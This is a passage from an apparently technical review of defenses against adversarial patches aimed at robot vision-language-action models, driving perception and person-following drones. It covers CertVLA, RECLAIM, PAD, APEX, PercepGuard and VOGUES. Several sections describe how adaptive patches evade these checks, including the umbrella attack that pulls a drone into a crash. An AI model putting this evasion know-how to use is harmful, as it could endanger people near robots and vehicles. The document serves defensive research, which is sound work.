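|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Middle | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
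| Left | Right | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 |
| Middle | Left | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| Middle | Right | 0.05 | 0.35 | 7 |
| Right | Left | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Right | Middle | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.2 |

The model computes the left anchor with the patch in view. Adding the middle mask changes the action little, but adding the right mask hides the patch and changes the action sharply, so the defense drops this anchor. The middle anchor fails in the same way. The right anchor passes both comparisons, and the arm carries it out. The last row shows why the normal variation matters. Its distance of 0.06 is acceptable, but the same distance in the row above would give a normalized value of 3 and a rejection.

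If every anchor fails, the robot still carries out the one with the smallest recorded score and marks the action as uncertified, meaning that no guarantee covers it. The choice of anchor is rough because the defense stops examining each anchor at its first failure.

### Setting the threshold

A single score summarizes an episode $e$:

$$S_e = \max_q \, \min_i \, \max_j \, z_{e,q,i,j}.$$

The expression is easiest to read from the right. For each first mask $i$, the inner maximum is the largest disagreement over all second masks $j$, which gives 15, 7 and 1.2 in the example. The minimum is the value for the best first mask, so this query scores 1.2. The outer maximum is the score of the worst query $q$ in the episode. If the other two queries score 0.9 and 1.4, the episode scores 1.4, which is the lowest threshold at which every query would have had an acceptable anchor.

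Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ by conformal calibration, a statistical method that relies only on how past results rank. They compute the scores of $n$ further clean episodes, separate from those used for the normal variation, and sort them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of clean episodes that the designer is willing to leave without a certificate. If a new clean episode is of the same kind as the earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. Its score is therefore at most $\tau$ with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$.

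Suppose nine clean episodes score 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 4.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $k$ is 5 and the threshold is 1.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 9 and the threshold rises to 4.1. Far fewer clean episodes then lose their certificate, but the attacker has more room, because the permitted distance for a pair with a normal variation of 0.05 grows from 0.075 to 0.205.

This argument requires the episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Moving the camera after calibration breaks this condition. The defense can also break it, because a defended robot acts on masked images and so may pass through states that don't occur in calibration episodes recorded without the defense.

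### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem concerns a single query. It assumes that the patch fits inside a square of a stated size in the image, and that the masks meet the same covering condition as for traffic signs. If the defense accepts an action $\widehat{A}$ with first mask $i$, then some mask $j^*$ exists for which

$$d(A^{\text{clean}}_{i,j^*}, \widehat{A}) \le \tau\,(Q_{i,j^*}+\epsilon).$$

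As in PatchCleanser's proof, some mask $j^*$ hides the patch, so the model's output under masks $i$ and $j^*$ is the same as it would be without an attack. The defense compared the anchor with the result for each choice of second mask, including $j^*$, and all the comparisons passed. The bound therefore holds even if nobody knows which mask hid the patch, and it holds for any pattern, including one designed by an attacker who knows the defense.

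The accepted anchor may still come from an image that shows the patch. In the example, a weaker patch might move the left anchor only 0.03 away from the action computed with the patch hidden. The normalized distance would be 1.5, so the defense would accept the manipulated action. The theorem limits this manipulation to 0.03 but doesn't prevent it.

The second theorem covers a whole episode. If every query passes, every run of actions the robot carries out is within the tolerance of a run computed with the patch erased, even if the patch moves between queries. But each comparison starts from the state the robot has reached, not the state it would have reached without an attack, so an attacker could push the arm in the same direction by the full tolerance at every query.

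A limit on the average size of the errors may therefore protect less than it seems to. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) exposed OpenVLA-OFT to a patch for five runs of actions, or two seconds, and then removed it. The robot finished only 36.2% of LIBERO-Long episodes, compared with all of them when no patch had appeared. When the team replaced the patch with errors of the same average size, the robot finished 89.9% of episodes if the errors were in random directions and 87.0% if they were in one constant direction. The experiment shows that errors of equal average size can do very different amounts of harm, and that a few uncertified actions early on can decide whether an episode succeeds, even if the later ones are certified. It doesn't show a certified episode failing, because the errors weren't confined to CertVLA's tolerance.

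To guarantee task success, Lu and colleagues add a condition called dual-mask rollout correctness. It holds if the robot completes the task in every rollout (one complete run through the task) whose actions all stay within the tolerance of patch-free ones. A certified rollout must then succeed, but the condition assumes most of what an engineer would want to find out. A computer can check PatchCleanser's counterpart, which requires 666 correct labels for an image. Checking Lu and colleagues' condition would mean examining the infinitely many paths that the tolerance permits. One certified rollout that failed would disprove the condition for its task, but their result tables count only the certified rollouts that succeeded.

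CertVLA also doesn't guarantee that at least one action will pass. On a clean image, one good first mask is enough. An attacker can put the patch where this mask doesn't cover it, and the masks that do cover it may fail even on clean images because they also hide the object the arm has to grasp. The robot then continues without a certificate. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is a lower bound against every patch of the assumed size, whereas CertVLA's certified success rate is measured in tests with particular attacks, so a different patch could lower it.

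Earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward, gave guarantees for whole episodes by bounding the total reward. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds random noise to every observation and proves that the total reward stays above a certain level, even if an attack changes individual actions. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes such bounds by convex optimization. A bound on reward is closer to what a robot's owner cares about than a bound on each action. However, the 2021 tests used simple tasks such as Pong and Cartpole, and guarantees based on noise hold only if the overall size of the attacker's changes is limited, while a patch can change a few pixels by any amount. For robots guided by cameras, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor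 Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) derives a probabilistic limit on how far the actions deviate over a rollout.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Lu and colleagues tested four models on LIBERO. The first number in each cell is the percentage of attacked episodes that the defended robot completed. The second is the percentage that it completed with every query certified.

| Model | Spatial, patch | Object, patch | Goal, patch | Long, patch | Average, patch | Average, texture |
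|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned | 96 / 96 | 96 / 64 | 96 / 94 | 88 / 76 | 94 / 82.5 | 70.25 / 56.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98 / 98 | 94 / 94 | 98 / 98 | 86 / 86 | 94 / 94 | 78 / 76.75 |
| π0 | 82 / 36 | 92 / 84 | 86 / 61 | 74 / 66 | 83.5 / 61.75 | 84 / 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 96 / 72 | 97 / 89 | 84 / 68 | 86 / 77 | 90.75 / 76.5 | 94.5 / 88.5 |

In the texture attacks, the pattern covers an object's surface instead of a flat patch. The theorems apply to both kinds of attack as long as the visible part of the pattern fits inside the assumed square. On the Long suite, the textures reduced the two OpenVLA models to 37% and 40% success, while π0.5 still completed 90% of episodes.

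Every successful patch episode with OpenVLA-OFT was also certified, but more than half of π0's successes on the Spatial suite were not. An episode loses its certificate if a single query fails, and a 220-step Spatial episode has 28 queries at eight actions each. If each query independently passed 97.5% of the time, only about half of such episodes would be certified.

The table omits results for attacked robots without the defense, so the defense's benefit has to be estimated from other studies. It is probably large for OpenVLA-OFT, since one undefended version had less than 6% success under UPA-RFAS in Lu's earlier tests. For the original OpenVLA, *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports 0% success under both UADA and UPA-RFAS in all four suites. But CertVLA's OpenVLA had additional training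 on doubly masked images, which presumably explains part of the 94%, since the original model completed only 76.5% of episodes without a patch in an earlier study.

The evidence that CertVLA protects π0 is much weaker. Without a defense, π0 completed 86% of episodes under UPA-RFAS in Lu's earlier tests. Wang and colleagues measured between 53% and 97% depending on the suite, or 76% on average. With CertVLA, π0 completed 83.5%, which is between these averages, so it is hard to tell whether the defense helped at all. VLA-Hijack, an attack that suppresses the model's perception of its own arm, would be a more revealing test because it reduced π0's success to between 8% and 40% in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

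Lu and colleagues also varied the masks. For a fixed patch size, a finer grid allows smaller masks, which considerably improved OpenVLA-OFT's success rate and raised the certified rate for both tested models. Larger masks hid more of what the robot needed to see and lowered both rates. Certifying against larger patches also lowered both rates. π0 tolerated large masks better than OpenVLA-OFT did.

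The physical test used π0.5 to control one arm of a two-armed Piper robot, with one camera facing the scene and another on the wrist. The robot had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, ten times in each condition. It succeeded nine times without a patch and four times with one. With the patch present and the defense on, it succeeded six times, and three of those successes were certified. Two extra successes in ten are weak evidence, because a defense with no effect would produce a gap of two or more, in either direction, about half the time.

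The paper's main text doesn't report how often the defended models succeed when there is no patch. For OpenVLA-OFT, the defense probably lowers that success rate by a few percentage points at most, because it masks the image even when there is no attack, and the defended model still reached 94% under attack. Undefended versions reached 97% to 98% without a patch. There is no comparable figure for π0.5 on the real arm.

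### Calibration, camera distance and computing time

All the main results use $\alpha = 0.5$, which lets up to half of clean episodes lose their certificate. The robot doesn't stop in those episodes, but a certificate that can be missing this often without an attack is a poor warning signal. A smaller $\alpha$ would loosen the tolerance and make certificates more common.

The results also fit this setting poorly. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is roughly the median calibration score, so about half of new clean episodes should pass. An attack should make passing harder, yet 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's episodes under patch attack both passed and succeeded. Most likely, the test episodes differed systematically from the calibration episodes, so exchangeability didn't hold. The guarantee about clean episodes depends on exchangeability, although the two theorems don't.

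Patch size is a more serious problem, because both theorems require the patch to stay within the certified size in every image. In one series of tests, Lu and colleagues certified patches up to 38 pixels wide, covering 2.9% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. UPA-RFAS patches cover about 5%, or a square 50 pixels wide, and Wu and colleagues used 50-pixel patches in both the external and the wrist view.

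A wrist camera also moves toward the object the arm is reaching for, so a patch can grow past the size limit in the image during a single reach, as a sticker can when a car approaches a sign. The defense can't detect this because it never locates the patch. If no mask hides the patch completely, the model may give the attacker's action whichever second mask is applied, and the robot would mark that action as certified.

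Using two cameras also complicates the masking. A patch visible to both appears at a different place in each image, so erasing it requires a suitable mask in both images. Covering every pair of positions with a grid of 64 masks would take 64², or 4,096, combinations. The main text defines coverage for one region and doesn't explain how the masks in the two views are paired.

Wang and colleagues describe CertVLA's computing overhead as substantial, but neither they nor the main text of the CertVLA paper gives a latency. The speed measurements in *VLA-HWBench* allow an estimate. On a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built for robots, one call takes 250 milliseconds for OpenVLA-OFT and 405 for π0.5. With an 8 × 8 grid, one of the settings Lu and colleagues tried, CertVLA makes 66 calls even if the first anchor passes: one on the unmasked image, one for the anchor and 64 for the second masks.

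If the calls run one after another, OpenVLA-OFT would take at least 16.5 seconds to certify eight actions that take 0.4 seconds to carry out. A Spatial episode with 28 queries would require nearly eight minutes of computing. When early anchors fail, the number of calls rises, to as many as 4,161 per query. The fastest version of π0.5 that Xu and colleagues measured takes 44 milliseconds per call, which would cut the minimum to 2.9 seconds. Running many masked copies at once on a larger processor would also reduce the time.

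LIBERO's simulation pauses while the model computes, so these delays don't affect the success rates in the table. An arm sorting objects on a still table could also wait and work very slowly, but one that hands things to people or picks from a moving belt could not. Defenses without a guarantee can be much faster. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 549 milliseconds per control step for a method that looks for the patch and edits it out of the image.

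## Finding and removing patches while the robot works

Lu and colleagues' CertVLA has to run the model under dozens of masks before the arm can move because it never locates the patch. Removal defenses look for the patch, edit that part of the image and pass the edited image to the unchanged model. They don't require the defender to assume a patch size, but they offer no proven guarantee. The attack may succeed if the search misses the patch, and the defense itself can make the robot fail if it mistakes a cup for a patch and erases it.

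A defense can look for patches using the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the output. Patches tend to receive high attention, but so do the gripper and the object it is reaching for. BYOVLA, a method from 2025, uses other AI models to identify parts of the scene that don't matter for the task. It alters each part slightly and, if the robot's predicted action is sensitive to the change, paints over the part or recolors it. Zhu and colleagues object that the extra models take computing time, and that an action's sensitivity to a region doesn't show which edit would work best. Their method, RECLAIM (November 2026), uses only the robot's model and doesn't modify it, whereas the defense in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* retrains the vision encoder.

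### How RECLAIM picks an edit

RECLAIM first looks for regions that hold the model's attention steadily. It divides the image into a grid, keeps a running average of the attention on each cell, and divides this average by how much the attention fluctuates. A patch that stays in view should therefore score high. RECLAIM then uses the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's position to work out which cells show the arm, and discounts their scores:

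$$E_i = \frac{Z_i\,e^{-\gamma G_i}}{\sum_j Z_j}.$$

$Z_i$ is the steady attention on cell $i$, and $G_i$ measures how much of the cell the arm or gripper covers, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, so a fully covered cell keeps 37% of its score. RECLAIM groups the cells with the highest remaining scores into at most five boxes.

The discount doesn't protect objects on the table, so a box may contain something the robot needs to see. RECLAIM therefore tries nine edits on each box before it commits to one. They include gray fill, blurring and inpainting, which continues the surrounding colors into the box. With five boxes, there are 45 edited images. The model processes each one, and RECLAIM records how much attention the box still attracts and how uncertain the model is about its next action. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the model spreads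 its probability over many values for each part of the movement instead of putting most of it on one.

An edit qualifies only if it removes enough of the box's attention and still leads to a valid action. A different kind of edit to the same box must also leave a similar pattern of attention on the rest of the image, which makes it less likely that the effect is a quirk of one edit. RECLAIM ranks the qualifying edits by

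$$J = r + 0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|},$$

where $r$ is the share of the box's attention that the edit removes, $\Delta H$ the drop in entropy, and $s$ a scale for the ordinary variation in entropy on normal images. Suppose a box attracts 40% of the model's attention. Gray fill cuts this to 4%, so $r$ is 0.9, but it raises the entropy by $s$, which lowers the score by 0.15 to 0.75. Inpainting cuts the attention to only 8%, so $r$ is 0.8, but it lowers the entropy by $s$ and scores 0.95. RECLAIM chooses inpainting. If no edit qualifies, the model receives the original image.

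Neither part of the score measures whether the action is right. A model can be confident in a wrong action, and erasing the object that the arm should pick up also removes a lot of attention. Comparing different kinds of edit makes such mistakes less likely but can't rule them out.

RECLAIM runs the full search every 20 control steps and keeps the chosen edit in between. If the arm moves into the edited box or the model stops producing valid actions, RECLAIM drops the edit until the next search. It also stores up to three recently edited boxes for 120 steps and tests them again at each search, along with the new candidates. This helps when the attention map misses a patch that an earlier search found.

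### Tests on 40 simulated tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM with OpenVLA on all 40 LIBERO tasks. They ran 80 episodes without a patch and 240 with each type of patch. The patches measured 50 by 50 pixels and stayed in the same place in the image throughout. For comparison, they ran a faster version of PAD, a patch-removal method for object detectors from *PAD* (2024) by Jing, Wang and colleagues. They also replaced the patch with a plain gray square to see how RECLAIM reacts to a harmless patch. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed its task.

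| Patch | Defense | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 68.8 |
| None | RECLAIM | 85.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 67.5 |
| Gray square | None | 80.0 | 76.7 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 67.9 |
| Gray square | RECLAIM | 58.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 28.3 | 59.2 |
| UADA | None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UADA | PAD | 26.7 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 18.3 | 40.8 |
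| UADA | RECLAIM | 38.3 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 38.3 | 52.9 |

RECLAIM restored about three quarters of the success rate lost to the UADA patch. It edited less of the image than PAD, 6.9% on average compared with 11.0%, and its edits matched the patch's position better. With the same settings, the success rate was 53.8% under the attack from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense*, 54.6% under UPA-RFAS and 38.3% under an attack that disrupts the direction of the arm's movements. Without a defense, it was below 9% under all of them.

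RECLAIM helped NORA, another open VLA, much less. A UADA patch lowered NORA's success from 61.3% to 37.1%, and RECLAIM raised it only to 40.1%. Zhu and colleagues count this as evidence that RECLAIM can protect different models, but a three-point gain could easily be chance. The exact figure, 40.12%, also doesn't match any whole number of successes in 240 episodes, so the runs with and without the defense may not be fully comparable.

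The team also tested RECLAIM with parts switched off. When it skipped the scoring and filled all the candidate boxes with gray, success under UADA fell from 52.9% to 7.1%. When it searched afresh at every step and kept nothing from the previous one, success fell to 4.2%, even though this version ran the model 4.5 times as often. This version's edits also matched the patch's position much less well. An edit apparently has to stay in place for a while to help the robot.

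Other parts mattered less. Success was still 47.9% with inpainting as the only permitted edit, so the other eight edits added five percentage points. Removing the discount for the arm lowered success to 50.4%, a loss of six episodes in 240, all in the Goal suite.

### What RECLAIM costs without an attack

Without a patch, RECLAIM hardly changed overall success, but success on the Long suite fell from 50% to 30%. A loss of four episodes out of 20 is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is much stronger with the gray square in view, where RECLAIM lowered success on Long from 53.3% to 28.3% over 60 episodes. The drop was the same size with a square made from the UADA patch's shuffled pixels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors build up over the longer tasks.

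With the gray square in the scene, RECLAIM lowered the success rate across all suites from 67.9% to 59.2%. Its edits hardly overlapped with the square, so edits elsewhere in the scene most likely caused the drop. On the Spatial suite, success fell by almost 22 points. An ordinary object left on the table could therefore make a robot with this defense perform noticeably worse.

RECLAIM roughly doubled the average time per control step, from 265 to 549 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The faster version of PAD averaged 2.4 seconds. But RECLAIM's average combines ordinary steps of 263 milliseconds with full searches of about 5.9 seconds. A real arm would have to stop for almost six seconds after every 20 small movements, or keep moving based on an old image.

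A patch that comes into view just after a search can also remain unedited for up to 19 steps. The tests didn't cover this case, because every patch was in place from the start.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of tests against adaptive attackers. Zhu and colleagues made all their patches in advance and optimized none of them against RECLAIM. An attacker who knows the method could look for a patch that misleads the model without holding its attention, or one that causes RECLAIM to erase something useful. The 52.9% figure therefore applies only to attackers who don't take the defense into account.

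### How PAD and APEX find patches

Researchers have run adaptive tests on older removal methods, which look for unusual image statistics and don't use a robot's attention. PAD combines two clues. One is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. In an ordinary photograph, one piece of road or wall says a lot about the piece next to it. Mutual information measures this connection between two regions $A$ and $B$:

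$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A\mid B).$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the pixel values in image region $A$, and $H(A\mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains once region $B$ is known. The difference between them is the mutual information of the two regions. PAD moves a small window across the image and computes its mutual information with the neighboring windows on all four sides. A low value suggests a patch.

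PAD's other clue is image quality. A pasted patch has usually been processed differently from the rest of the picture, so it changes by a different amount when PAD recompresses the whole image. This works less well for a printed patch, because the camera records it together with its surroundings. Jing and colleagues found that mutual information was the better clue for printed patches. The patches in the RECLAIM tests were digital, which probably helped PAD.

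PAD combines the two clues into one map and keeps the most suspicious 20% of the pixels. It then removes isolated specks and compares the remaining suspicious pixels with outlines from Segment Anything (SAM), a general model that divides images into regions. Finally, it blacks out every region that is more than half suspicious. Because the 20% is a fixed share, even a clean image has suspicious pixels, and the later steps have to discard them. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, they discarded enough that one detector's average precision without an attack fell only from 96.13% to 96.11%.

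*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) develops the same idea in a method called APEX. APEX first runs the object detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1, where 0.5 is typical, and searches for patches only inside the resulting boxes. A small patch takes up more of a box than of the whole picture, so its statistics stand out more. APEX also blurs the image before it computes mutual information, because blurring weakens natural textures more than a patch's blocks of color. It combines the mutual information map with a second map that marks abrupt edges, uses SAM to outline the patch, and fills the outlined area with an inpainting model.

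Across eight types of patch, APEX located 62% to 82% of patches, compared with 40% to 69% for PAD. But it takes 6.9 to 9.2 seconds per image on one graphics card and still takes 1.2 seconds on eight. It also did less well than RECLAIM in Zhu and colleagues' robot tests on the Object and Goal suites, where the arm completed 47.5% of episodes under UADA with APEX and 67.5% with RECLAIM. That isn't surprising, since APEX was tuned to protect people in photographs.

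### Attackers who know the defense

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of such methods. It tested 11 defenses on 11 detectors, using 94 patches and 94,000 images. One of the defenses, SAC ("Segment and Complete"), trains a neural network to outline patches and then removes them. Against patches designed to hide people but not to get past a defense, the detectors' average precision was 30.7% without a defense, 60.9% with SAC and 76.1% with PAD, another of the defenses. Patches designed to get past each defense easily defeated SAC, but PAD remained largely effective.

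SAC is vulnerable because it depends on a single trained network. An attacker with a copy of it can calculate gradients, which measure how each change to the patch alters the network's output, and use them to adjust the patch until SAC no longer marks it. Gradients are much harder to obtain for PAD because it passes its map through a series of filters and then through SAM.

PAD's good result partly reflects a weaker attack. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng and colleagues treated the gradients through SAM as unavailable and instead made the patch blend in with its surroundings. An attacker might do better by approximating the missing gradients or by searching without them. For their definition of an adaptive attack, Zheng and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense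 of Security*. The warning in that title applies here, and I would not treat PAD's result as proof that a determined attacker would fail.

PAD is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per image in the benchmark. In tests with printed patches, many other defenses did better because PAD tended to mistake people for patches. Wang and colleagues also saw PAD cover parts of people's bodies in their physical tests of APEX. In a car, such an error could hide a pedestrian from a detector that would otherwise have found them. In *False Positives Matter*, PAD's designers (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attribute these errors to the software not recognizing what it is removing. Their new method adds a reasoning step to correct false detections.

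PAD also worked better than SAC against an attack on driving scenes, though it didn't stop the attack. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes the patches used, which cause general-purpose AI models to report a nonexistent stop sign. The patches cover about 1% of the image and differ only slightly from the surface they replace. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

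| Model | No defense | SAC | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.3 | 33.3 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 37.2 | 32.1 | 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 7.6 |

Guo and colleagues optimized these patches on other vision models, not against either defense. SAC probably did poorly because it was trained on patches that look like noise, while these patches look much like the original scene. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the success rates may not apply to current models.

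Wang and colleagues tested APEX with three adaptive attacks, assuming an attacker who knows the whole method. The first is meant to reduce the number of boxes the detector finds, so that APEX has nowhere to search. The second matches the patch's colors to its surroundings to make it less conspicuous in the blurred image, and the third combines both. APEX still found the patches in the examples shown, and the detector's precision recovered to slightly below its level under ordinary patches. The paper gives these results only as curves and describes the protection as partial.

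The attacks were also weaker than their descriptions suggest. The color-matching attack is supposed to target mutual information, but its formula compares only the average and spread of the colors. Two regions can match on both and still have no mutual information. The paper also describes an attack on the edge map, but none of the three formulas in its appendix includes a term for it.

Wang and colleagues point out that the adaptive attacks take longer to compute. The slowest takes 50 seconds per round of optimization, compared with 18 for an ordinary patch. Over the 500 rounds they used, that adds up to about seven hours instead of two and a half. The extra time would hardly deter anyone willing to print a patch and place it in front of a robot.

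## PercepGuard: checking that an object moves like what it is called

Removal defenses search the image for a patch, so an attacker can try to make the patch less conspicuous. PercepGuard checks the perception module's output instead of the pixels. If the module reports a pedestrian, the object should move like a pedestrian over the next few frames. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) developed this check in *That Person Moves Like A Car* for attacks that give an object the wrong label. In their main example, a pattern on the back of a vehicle makes the car behind classify the vehicle as a person and brake hard on a highway.

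### How PercepGuard classifies a track

A perception module normally picks an object's class from its appearance and builds its track from a series of bounding boxes, without comparing the two. PercepGuard adds the comparison. It describes each box by four numbers (the horizontal and vertical position of its center, its height and its width) and feeds them, frame by frame, to a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier frames forward:

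$$g_i = R(b_i, g_{i-1}).$$

Here $b_i$ is the box in frame $i$, $g_i$ is the updated summary, and $R$ is the trained network. A final layer turns $g_i$ into a probability for each class. If the most probable class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

The network learns typical tracks from ordinary driving videos. Pedestrians have tall, narrow boxes that are often at the side of the picture and drift outward as the car with the camera passes. A car in front has a wider box that stays near the center. If the detector labels that car's box "person", the track still fits a car, and the mismatch triggers the alarm regardless of what caused the wrong label.

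Accuracy stopped improving after four or five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds for a camera that records 30 frames a second. But their test videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about one second of movement. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so a real car might need to track them for longer.

PercepGuard can't detect a patch that hides an object completely, because there is no track to check. It also does poorly when the label is right and the attacker only shifts the bounding boxes slightly. It flagged 4 of 400 scenes in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024).

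### Detection with and without the car's speed

On real driving videos, PercepGuard raised a false alarm for 5% of unattacked objects. It caught almost all simulated patches from attackers who ignored the defense. Adaptive attackers optimized their patches to change both the label and the boxes. PercepGuard still caught 98.7% of these attacks when the patch was 20 pixels wide, but only 85.7% at 60 pixels. A 60-pixel patch can cover the whole back of most cars in those videos.

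PercepGuard has a weak point because a camera measures movement relative to the car carrying it. When two cars drive at the same speed, the one in front hardly moves in the picture, much like a pedestrian seen from a stationary car. The attacker then only needs to make the car's bounding box taller for it to pass as a pedestrian. Man and colleagues therefore gave the network two more inputs, the camera car's speed and the object's relative speed. The table shows detection rates for adaptive attacks with 60-pixel patches.

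| Inputs to PercepGuard | Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | Camera | 85.7% |
| Boxes and speeds | Camera | 99.4% |
| Boxes and speeds | Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Boxes and speeds | Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Boxes and speeds | All three | 72.7% |

The car's own speed matters more than the lidar reading, probably because changes in a box's size already indicate relative speed. But the gain from adding speeds is uncertain because the first row comes from real videos and the others from a driving simulator.

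The team also drove behind a truck with a 40-inch monitor on its back, and in other runs cast the patterns with a projector. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. The other two took place at about two miles an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The adaptive patches in these road tests matched the 20-pixel size, so the tests don't show how PercepGuard would handle the larger patches that did better in simulation.

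*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a paper by another team, reports a weaker result for PercepGuard, an F1 score of 0.781 in a test with 147 attacked sequences. The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With equal numbers of attacked and clean sequences, a 99% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would give a score of about 0.97.

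### Checks on body parts, physical properties and lidar motion

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) looks for an object's parts instead of classifying its track. It uses pose estimation, which locates points such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers. The software draws a box around each set of parts and tries to pair it with one of the tracker's boxes. Two boxes can pair only if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover together. Any unpaired box or set of parts triggers an alarm. VOGUES can therefore catch some attacks that PercepGuard can't. For example, if an attack makes a pedestrian vanish from the tracker, pose estimation can still find the pedestrian's arms and legs.

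An attacker might move the parts along with the box, but this tends to produce impossible postures. A second recurrent network therefore checks whether the parts move plausibly over time. VOGUES detected 94% of ordinary attacks in physical tests, with false alarm rates of 1.8% in driving and 3.0% in video surveillance. It ran at 23 frames a second on a laptop.

The results against adaptive attackers are less reassuring. The paper's abstract says that these attackers need perturbations 30 times as strong as in earlier attacks, but the measurements show an increase of 49.9%. When Muller and colleagues restricted digital attacks to surfaces that a projector could reach, 85% still succeeded. VOGUES caught every successful adaptive attack in the physical tests, but those attacks used a projector that cost about $200, and ambient light washed out much of the pattern. Its protection in those tests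 thus depended heavily on the attacker's equipment, and an attacker could print a pattern instead of projecting it.

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses more kinds of evidence than PercepGuard. It estimates each object's position and size in three dimensions and combines them with its texture, its behavior and its interactions with other objects. For example, cars slow down at stop signs, so the behavior of nearby cars is evidence about a sign with a doubtful label. A statistical model called a conditional random field weighs this evidence and proposes a label for every object. PhySense can therefore correct a wrong label as well as flag it, and it did both for over 99% of misclassified objects. Yu and colleagues also tested adaptive attackers and describe the defense as "not bulletproof" against them.

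*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents a method for lidar called 3D-TC2. A network uses the previous 20 lidar frames to predict what each cell in a map around the car will contain, and a separate detector finds objects in the current frame. If the detector reports a car where the network predicted that most cells would contain only background, the software flags the car as fake. The method detected more than 98% of fake cars and ran 41 times a second.

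You et al. inserted each fake object into a single frame, with only clean frames before it. That makes the object easy to spot, because a real car doesn't suddenly appear eight meters ahead. They didn't test a fake car that stays in view. After a second or two, it would have a history of its own, and the prediction network might predict that it would be there.

### A patterned umbrella against drones that follow people

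*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to get past this whole family of checks. It targets a drone that follows a person, using a patch printed on an umbrella. The patch makes the drone's tracker draw too small a box around the person. The drone responds as if the person had moved away and flies closer, until it crashes or someone can catch it with a net.

The team rendered the umbrella into recorded video and ran four trackers on the edited video. One version of the pattern was designed without regard to the defenses, and others were adapted to account for PercepGuard or VOGUES. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which each defense raised an alarm.

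| Defense | No umbrella | Ordinary umbrella | Pattern that ignores the defense | Pattern adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7 | not reported | 60.7 | 2.8 |
| VOGUES | 3.7 | 66.3 | 88.8 | 52.4 |

PercepGuard almost stopped working against the adapted pattern. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but an ordinary umbrella set it off more often than the attack did, so an alarm does little to distinguish an attacker from someone carrying an ordinary umbrella. This is probably because any umbrella hides parts of the body that the software expects to find. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce these false alarms but also let more attacks through.

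The third defense in the test, VisionGuard, forecasts the vehicle's own speed from recent values and raises an alarm when the actual speed differs too much from the forecast. This can catch an attack that makes detections flicker and the vehicle jerk in response. In a simulated flight, VisionGuard missed the umbrella attack at every threshold that Xie and colleagues tried, including some at which a flight with no attack set off the alarm. The test used only one flight of each kind, so it shows that the attack can evade VisionGuard but not how often.

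Some features of the PercepGuard and VOGUES tests favored the attacker. Xie and colleagues used videos of the same people and places they had used to design the pattern. They ran PercepGuard on the boxes alone, without the drone's speed, and had to rebuild part of VOGUES because its designers hadn't released it. They tested the adapted patterns only as renderings. In separate physical tests, printed umbrellas without the adaptation drew a drone to within half a meter in every trial for two of the four trackers, though an experimenter carried the drone by hand.

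### Why a consistent track cost the attacker little

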